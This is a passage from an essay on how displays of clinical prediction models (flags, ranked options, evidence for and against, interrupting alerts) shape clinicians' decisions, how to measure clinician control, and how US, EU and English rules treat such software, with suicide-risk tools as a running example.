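|---|---|
| Flag | "Unlikely to improve." |
| Question to investigate | "Has anything in his life changed since treatment began?" |
| List of options | "Telephone review; extra sessions; discussion in supervision." |
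| Evidence on an option | "Telephone review. For: he has stopped replying to messages. Against: he asked for written contact." |
| Recommendation | "Move him to face-to-face therapy." |

A question is useful because the answer can add information the model didn't have. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study said without prompting that a good next step would be to collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds, or by using ultrasound. One said they would settle a disagreement with the program about fluids this way. A display could suggest such a check whenever the doctor's plan differs from the program's, and the doctor would then decide with better evidence.

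The order of a list of options and the extra details shown with it influence people, even when the list seems to leave the choice open. Sivaraman and colleagues' fullest display ranked five treatments by score and used colour to show how often past clinicians had chosen each. One participant gave up a plan to restart a vasopressor after seeing how few others would have done so. Some worried that novices would copy common mistakes. With this display, participants also rated their cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale than with no advice. Weighing more possibilities may have taken more effort, but this display always came last, so the order could also explain the difference.

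A list also gives limited protection when the top item is wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, the screen showed five drugs, and to make a recommendation wrong, the researchers changed only the top one. The other four were reasonable choices, but clinicians' scores still fell.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that software should comment on the practitioner's ideas instead of offering its own. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The program narrows these to three without ranking them. The doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and the program lists the evidence for it (such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding) and against it (such as its asymmetric shape and itching). She can then ask about the other two.

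Miller bases this on research into how experts think. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Software that justifies only its own recommendation does not help with that search.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions than people who saw recommendations, and relied on the software less. But they were slightly more likely to under-rely on it, which means not using its output when it was right.

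Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore. He accepts that it takes more effort and that practitioners may ignore the evidence, as many ignore explanations. Mastrianni and colleagues' summary display also gave information without a recommendation, and did not clearly help people who were short of time. SilverCloud's supporters could probably use such a tool for a few difficult patients at most.

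The approach is also easier to apply to a diagnosis than to a treatment. Bleeding can count as evidence that a lesion is cancer because doctors have compared many lesions with their laboratory results. Evidence in favour of a telephone review would have to include the review's treatment effect, which an ordinary prediction model doesn't estimate. The example in the table gives only practical considerations, and the designers would have to label them as such.

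### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another option is to show the recommendation only after the practitioner has recorded her own decision. Miller describes experiments in which making people think before they accepted advice, for instance by having them decide first, slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve their performance, and they liked this design least. Reviewing earlier work, Mastrianni and colleagues add that such a delay can make people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong. The delay may therefore have the same weakness as a flag.

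People can still change a decision after writing it down. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for simulated patients, then saw an AI suggestion, which was sometimes unsafe, and could revise the dose. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 cases (46%). Doctors whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe suggestion.

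Under time pressure, it matters more whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with people who were not experts in the task. In one, the AI's prediction came first, and people with less time were less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to give it up for the AI's recommendation. In both, people in a hurry tended to stay with whatever came first. In a third experiment, advice given at the start led to faster answers with similar accuracy under time pressure, which is a reason to show it early when time is short.

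Recording a practitioner's first decision before she sees the output lets researchers tell whether the output changed her mind, whatever effect this step has on accuracy.

### Interrupting the practitioner

An alert's placement can have an even larger effect than its wording. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at three groups of neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological diseases raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient. When a patient checked in, a model used their health record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the computer randomly chose one of two alerts.

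The interrupting alert opened a window on the clinician's screen with a prompt to assess the patient's suicide risk. The passive alert showed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel of patient information and opened the same window only if she moved the pointer over them. Both alerts used the same model and offered the same choices in the window.

| | Interrupting alert | Passive alert |
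|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rate of decisions to assess patients was about 11 times as high with the interrupting alert. Walsh and colleagues describe it as 18 times as high, but that figure is the odds ratio (17.7, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 48.8). The difference was smaller for documented assessments, because clinicians who saw the interrupting alert recorded an assessment for only about half of the patients they had decided to assess. Some may have done the assessment without recording it, and others may have clicked the button without doing the assessment.

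A year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. So the passive label did no better than showing nothing, although this comparison isn't randomised. A designer who puts a flag in a side panel can't assume that anyone will act on it.

The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevented suicide attempts, and the researchers found no attempts in either group within 30 days. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the model were well calibrated, we would expect about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may be missing from the medical centre's records. Assessments can't explain the difference, because almost nobody in the passive group had one. The model most likely overestimated risk in these clinics.

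### Prompting an assessment and prescribing a treatment

Even with perfect calibration, about 97 of every 100 patients who triggered an alert would not have attempted suicide in the following month. The alert recommended an action, so it was more than a flag, but this many false alarms is tolerable only because the action was to ask the patient some questions. A mistaken prompt takes a few minutes and may cause some embarrassment or stigma, and the clinician can correct the mistake from the patient's answers. Clinicians can decide that a conversation is worthwhile without knowing a treatment effect.

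If the same window had advised neurologists to admit these patients to a psychiatric ward, most of the admissions would have been unnecessary, and some could have caused harm before anyone noticed. The trial shows that an interruption can make clinicians many times more likely to choose an action. Designers should therefore use interruptions only for actions that are safe when the prediction is wrong or supported by good evidence.

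Alert windows also have to be rare, because a clinician who saw one at every visit would soon learn to close them unread. The model limited alerts to 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge this problem of alert fatigue and note that clinicians prefer passive alerts despite knowing they might miss them.

A prompt also needs a clear next step. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes plans to add a suicide risk model to mental health care in three large American health systems. At present, patients fill in the PHQ-9, which includes a question about suicidal thoughts. A worrying answer should lead to a full assessment, and confirmed risk to a referral or emergency care. The process may stop if the patient skips the questionnaire or denies having such thoughts. The model could give clinicians another reason to continue, and they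 would already know the next step.

### Measuring who is in control

Designers often promise that practitioners will remain in control, but that promise is hard to check unless designers define control. Observers can check whether practitioners can disagree with the output without penalty, whether they have time to do so, whether they succeed in overruling it when it is wrong, and whether managers use the predictions to rank them.

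Software can build in small penalties for disagreeing. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, a busy practitioner has an incentive to accept. Researchers can count the extra steps, then remove them for a random half of users to see whether more people disagree. Legal fears are harder to observe. The Vanderbilt team met the medical centre's lawyers before the trial to avoid exposing clinicians to unintended liability, and Mastrianni and colleagues call for clear policies on who is responsible when practitioners use such tools. A hospital could also compare patients with similar outcomes to check whether managers question decisions more often when they went against the output than when they followed it.

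Researchers should record separately how long practitioners take when they agree with the output and when they disagree, because an overall average can hide the difference. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without advice, but the same average could result if they accepted some suggestions instantly and struggled for two minutes over others. If disagreeing takes four minutes and the appointment allows two, practitioners are allowed to disagree but don't have time to.

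Judging how well practitioners overrule a model requires both the share of wrong outputs they reject and the share of right outputs they use. Somebody who ignores the display scores 100% on the first measure and badly on the second. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues shows why both matter. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Greater familiarity went with more confidence and lower accuracy. These clinicians had full control in that they were free to disagree, but they did not use that freedom well.

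Wrong outputs are rare in a good system, so researchers usually have to plant them, which would be unethical with real patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) describes a realistic simulation of an intensive care unit, in which doctors examined a mannequin, read the charts and gave their prescriptions to an experimenter playing the nurse. The team had tested the six cases on other doctors, who agreed with its ratings of safe and unsafe in 93% of judgements. Such tests should record doses and timing as well as acceptance, because a yes or no would miss the bargaining that Sivaraman and colleagues observed.

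Using predictions to rank staff affects how freely practitioners can use their judgement. SilverCloud's supporters worried that poor predictions would count against them. If a manager compares supporters by their patients' predictions, they have a reason to avoid difficult patients, or to follow the output because nobody will blame them for it. A service can check who has access to the predictions and whether they appear in staff appraisals.

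The records needed for these measurements could cause the same problem. A log of every time a practitioner overruled the model would help researchers find out whether she was right, but it would also let a manager list the people who overrule it most often. One solution is for a research team to keep the individual records and give managers only totals for the whole service.

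## Rules on informing and directing clinicians

Regulators also have to decide when software informs a clinician and when it directs one. In the United States, the answer helps determine whether the software is legally a medical device, which can mean that its maker needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

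1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results, or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them when deciding about a patient.

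Software has to meet all four criteria. SilverCloud's questionnaire scores would probably meet the first two. A model that analysed hourly oxygen readings would fail them, because the FDA treats such repeated readings as a pattern. A tool for patients or their carers fails the third criterion, however good its explanations are.

### What an independent review requires

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. It also recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. This information is general guidance, much like a Model Facts label.

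But FDA also recommends that the output include relevant information about the patient and anything unknown that could affect the result, such as missing or unexpected inputs. A general note alone doesn't meet this recommendation. For example, an anaesthetist would need to see the Utrecht nausea model's estimate of the type of operation.

One of FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because the radiologist's findings and other inputs are not clear to the clinician, she can't tell whether the developers validated the model on independent data, and she has no information about the key variables behind the recommendations. Another example, a ranked list of depression treatments based on published studies, fails because the clinician can't read the full studies or see which of them best match her patient.

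The mammogram example suggests that FDA wants some case-specific reasons, but the agency doesn't prescribe a method and accepts other ways of meeting the criterion. A clinician using a list based on guidelines can compare the patient with the guideline and see whether the recommendation follows. If the software uses a neural network, she can check the inputs and read about the validation, but she can't tell from a feature attribution whether the result was well founded. FDA doesn't exclude complex or proprietary software, so clinicians evidently don't have to retrace the calculation to review the basis for a recommendation, but it is unclear how much they do need to be able to check.

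### What FDA changed in 2026

In its 2022 guidance, FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that were arguably not in the statute. FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version of the new guidance on 29 January.

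| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Counts as a specific output, so it fails the third criterion | May benefit from the new policy on single outputs, but not if it supports an urgent decision |
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | FDA will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
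| Support for an urgent decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | FDA removed urgency from its reading of the third criterion, but such software still fails the fourth |

FDA's new policy on single recommendations is one of enforcement discretion, which means FDA does not intend to apply the device requirements even if the software is legally a device. This helps when, for example, a patient's allergies leave only one suitable drug. It would help less in mental health care, where professionals often disagree about the best treatment.

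The condition that the output be the only appropriate choice is also easier to apply to a drug than to a 24% risk, because a probability isn't something a clinician chooses. A developer with a risk score therefore has reason to consult FDA before relying on the policy.

The change on urgency makes little practical difference. FDA thinks a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software that alerts clinicians to sepsis or stroke is still a device. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure also remains a device, even though it doesn't suggest a treatment.

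FDA is concerned that people may accept a single output without considering other information. It is less concerned about lists, and even a ranked list of glaucoma treatments can qualify for the exemption. Oddly, a ranked list can qualify more easily than a probability, even though ranking treatments for a patient requires evidence about treatment effects and a probability requires only good calibration.

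The guidance describes FDA's current thinking and does not bind the agency or the public, so a developer can argue for a different reading of the statute. FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size.

### The American rule on model information

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, required general information about predictive tools. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification scheme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare pays providers less if they don't use certified software, and 99% of American hospitals reported having it in 2024.

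From 1 January 2025, HTI-1 required developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified system to give users 31 pieces of information in nine categories, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of this general guidance, including the intended patients, known risks, training data and external validation.

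In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping these requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, two of ONC's reasons were that nobody had shown the information to be clinically useful and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support rule unchanged.

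ONC cut back many of its other proposals but went ahead with this one. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, it removes both the information requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC is right that there is little evidence the information benefits clinicians, but hospitals can also use it when choosing a model, for example to check whether the training data included patients like their own. After HTI-5, hospitals will need to ask for those details in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers may still have obligations under such contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination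 laws. Developers who want the FDA exemption also still have a reason to publish much of the same information.

### The European Union's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend on whether a system is "high-risk", not on whether it informs or directs clinicians. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act lists further high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients.

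Article 13 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The company must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

The Article does not require a reason for each patient's result. The instructions must describe any features the system has for explaining its output, but the wording allows for systems that have none. The instructions also go to the hospital rather than to individual clinicians, so a clinician may never see them beside a prediction.

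Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The company must also design the system so that these people can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. But the Act sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice, and no test for measuring how often they do. A warning in the training materials might meet the wording without changing anyone's behaviour. It is unclear whether regulators will expect experimental evidence.

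Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of a decision that an organisation made about them using a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

This right is narrow. It applies only to systems on the Annex III list, so it would cover emergency triage but not most other clinical prediction systems, which are high-risk because they are medical devices. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The patient receives the explanation after the decision, which is too late to help the clinician make it. Explaining a decision is also different from explaining a prediction, since a hospital could describe how a doctor weighed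 a 24% risk against other facts without saying how much each of the patient's features contributed to that figure.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 13 and 14 therefore don't yet bind the makers of medical software. It is less certain whether Article 86 applies yet, because it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems but depends on that chapter's categories.

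It is also unclear how simple a model can be and still count as AI under the Act. A neural network clearly counts, but lawyers could dispute whether a formula with seven weights, like the nausea model, does.

### England's guideline on self-harm

English guidance on suicide prediction is stricter than either the American or the European rules. In its September 2022 guideline on self-harm (NG225), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells professionals not to use risk assessment tools or scales, or sort patients into low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that clinicians should instead focus on the person's needs and how to keep them safe.

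Although the guideline is not a statute, NICE expects professionals to take its recommendations fully into account when using their judgement, alongside the patient's needs and preferences (*Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation*, 2022).

The main reason for the advice is that the tools predict badly. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises a 2017 study in which most scales did no better than ratings by clinicians or the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse.

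*Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) asks training bodies to comply with the guideline and gives the tools' positive predictive value as under 5%. From this, the letter says the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time, which is a mistake because the figure leaves out everyone marked low risk. The low figure is still a strong argument against admitting everyone with a high score.

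NHS England reinforced the advice in 2025 with its national guidance, *Staying Safe from Suicide*, which calls risk categories of this kind "unacceptable". Suicidal impulses can change quickly. According to NB Medical's *Staying Safe from Suicide*, the guidance cites evidence that people may have no plan even minutes before they act. A category recorded earlier the same day may therefore be out of date.

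The guidance also emphasises that about 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were judged to be at low or no risk. Healthcare Conferences UK's *NHS England Releases New Guidance* puts this as four of the five such people who die each day in the UK. The figure is a strong reason not to refuse care because of a "low risk" label, but it doesn't prove that the labels contain no information. If a service labelled 9,500 patients low risk and 500 high risk, and four people in the low-risk group and one in the high-risk group died by suicide, the rate would still be nearly five times as high in the high-risk group.

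Some researchers have criticised the evidence review behind NG225 and want NICE to consider better evidence as it appears. A more accurate model might one day justify an exception to the ban on prediction, but it would not by itself justify using the prediction to choose treatment.

### Three displays compared

Ms Dunn, an invented patient, has an appointment at a mental health clinic two weeks after hospital treatment for self-harm. Nobody has to make a decision within minutes. A model has used her health record to predict whether she will harm herself again within a year, and the clinician might see any of these displays:

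- **Band with a general note:** "Risk: high. This model uses age and hospital records. It does not use anything the patient has said today."
- **Score with reasons:** "Risk: 24%. Features raising it most: two earlier admissions, recent discharge."
- **Instruction:** "Admit to a psychiatric ward."

The table shows how each place's rules would probably apply if the clinic were there. The EU column assumes that the model is high-risk and that the postponed duties are in force.

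| Display | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band with a general note | Probably a device, as it gives no information about Ms Dunn to review | Permitted with adequate instructions and oversight | Conflicts with the advice on tools and on risk categories |
| Score with reasons | Closer to exemption, but uncertain | Permitted on the same terms, though the reasons are optional | Conflicts with the advice on tools |
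| Instruction | Device | Permitted on the same terms, but over-reliance may be harder to prevent | Conflicts with the advice on deciding treatment |

In the United States, the designers could strengthen the case for exempting the band without adding reasons. They could tell the clinician that Ms Dunn's records from another hospital are missing, and describe how they developed and tested the model. The score needs that description too, because its two reasons don't show how well the model works. Exempting either display would still depend on whether FDA's policy on single outputs covers it.

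The instruction is very unlikely to be exempt. Ms Dunn could go to a ward, see a crisis team or receive regular follow-up, so admission is probably not the only appropriate option. A list of those options, with the guidelines that support them and the details of her case that match those guidelines, would be much more likely to be exempt.

In the EU, the same duties apply to all three displays, but the provider of the instruction would have to do more to ensure that clinicians can question it. If the clinic admitted Ms Dunn because of the instruction, she probably couldn't demand an explanation under Article 86, because the model is high-risk as a medical device. She might be able to demand one if an emergency department had used similar software for triage.

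In England, better explanations would not resolve the conflict, because NICE objects to using the prediction, with or without an explanation. It is harder to say which models the advice covers. NG225 covers people who have harmed themselves, and NICE reviewed the evidence on existing tools and scales. The Vanderbilt model screened neurology patients, many of whom had presumably never harmed themselves, and only prompted a conversation. An English hospital that wanted to use such a model would have to decide whether that prompt is the kind of prediction NICE rejects. The advice would not apply to a model that predicted only whether Ms Dunn's depression would improve, as SilverCloud's does.
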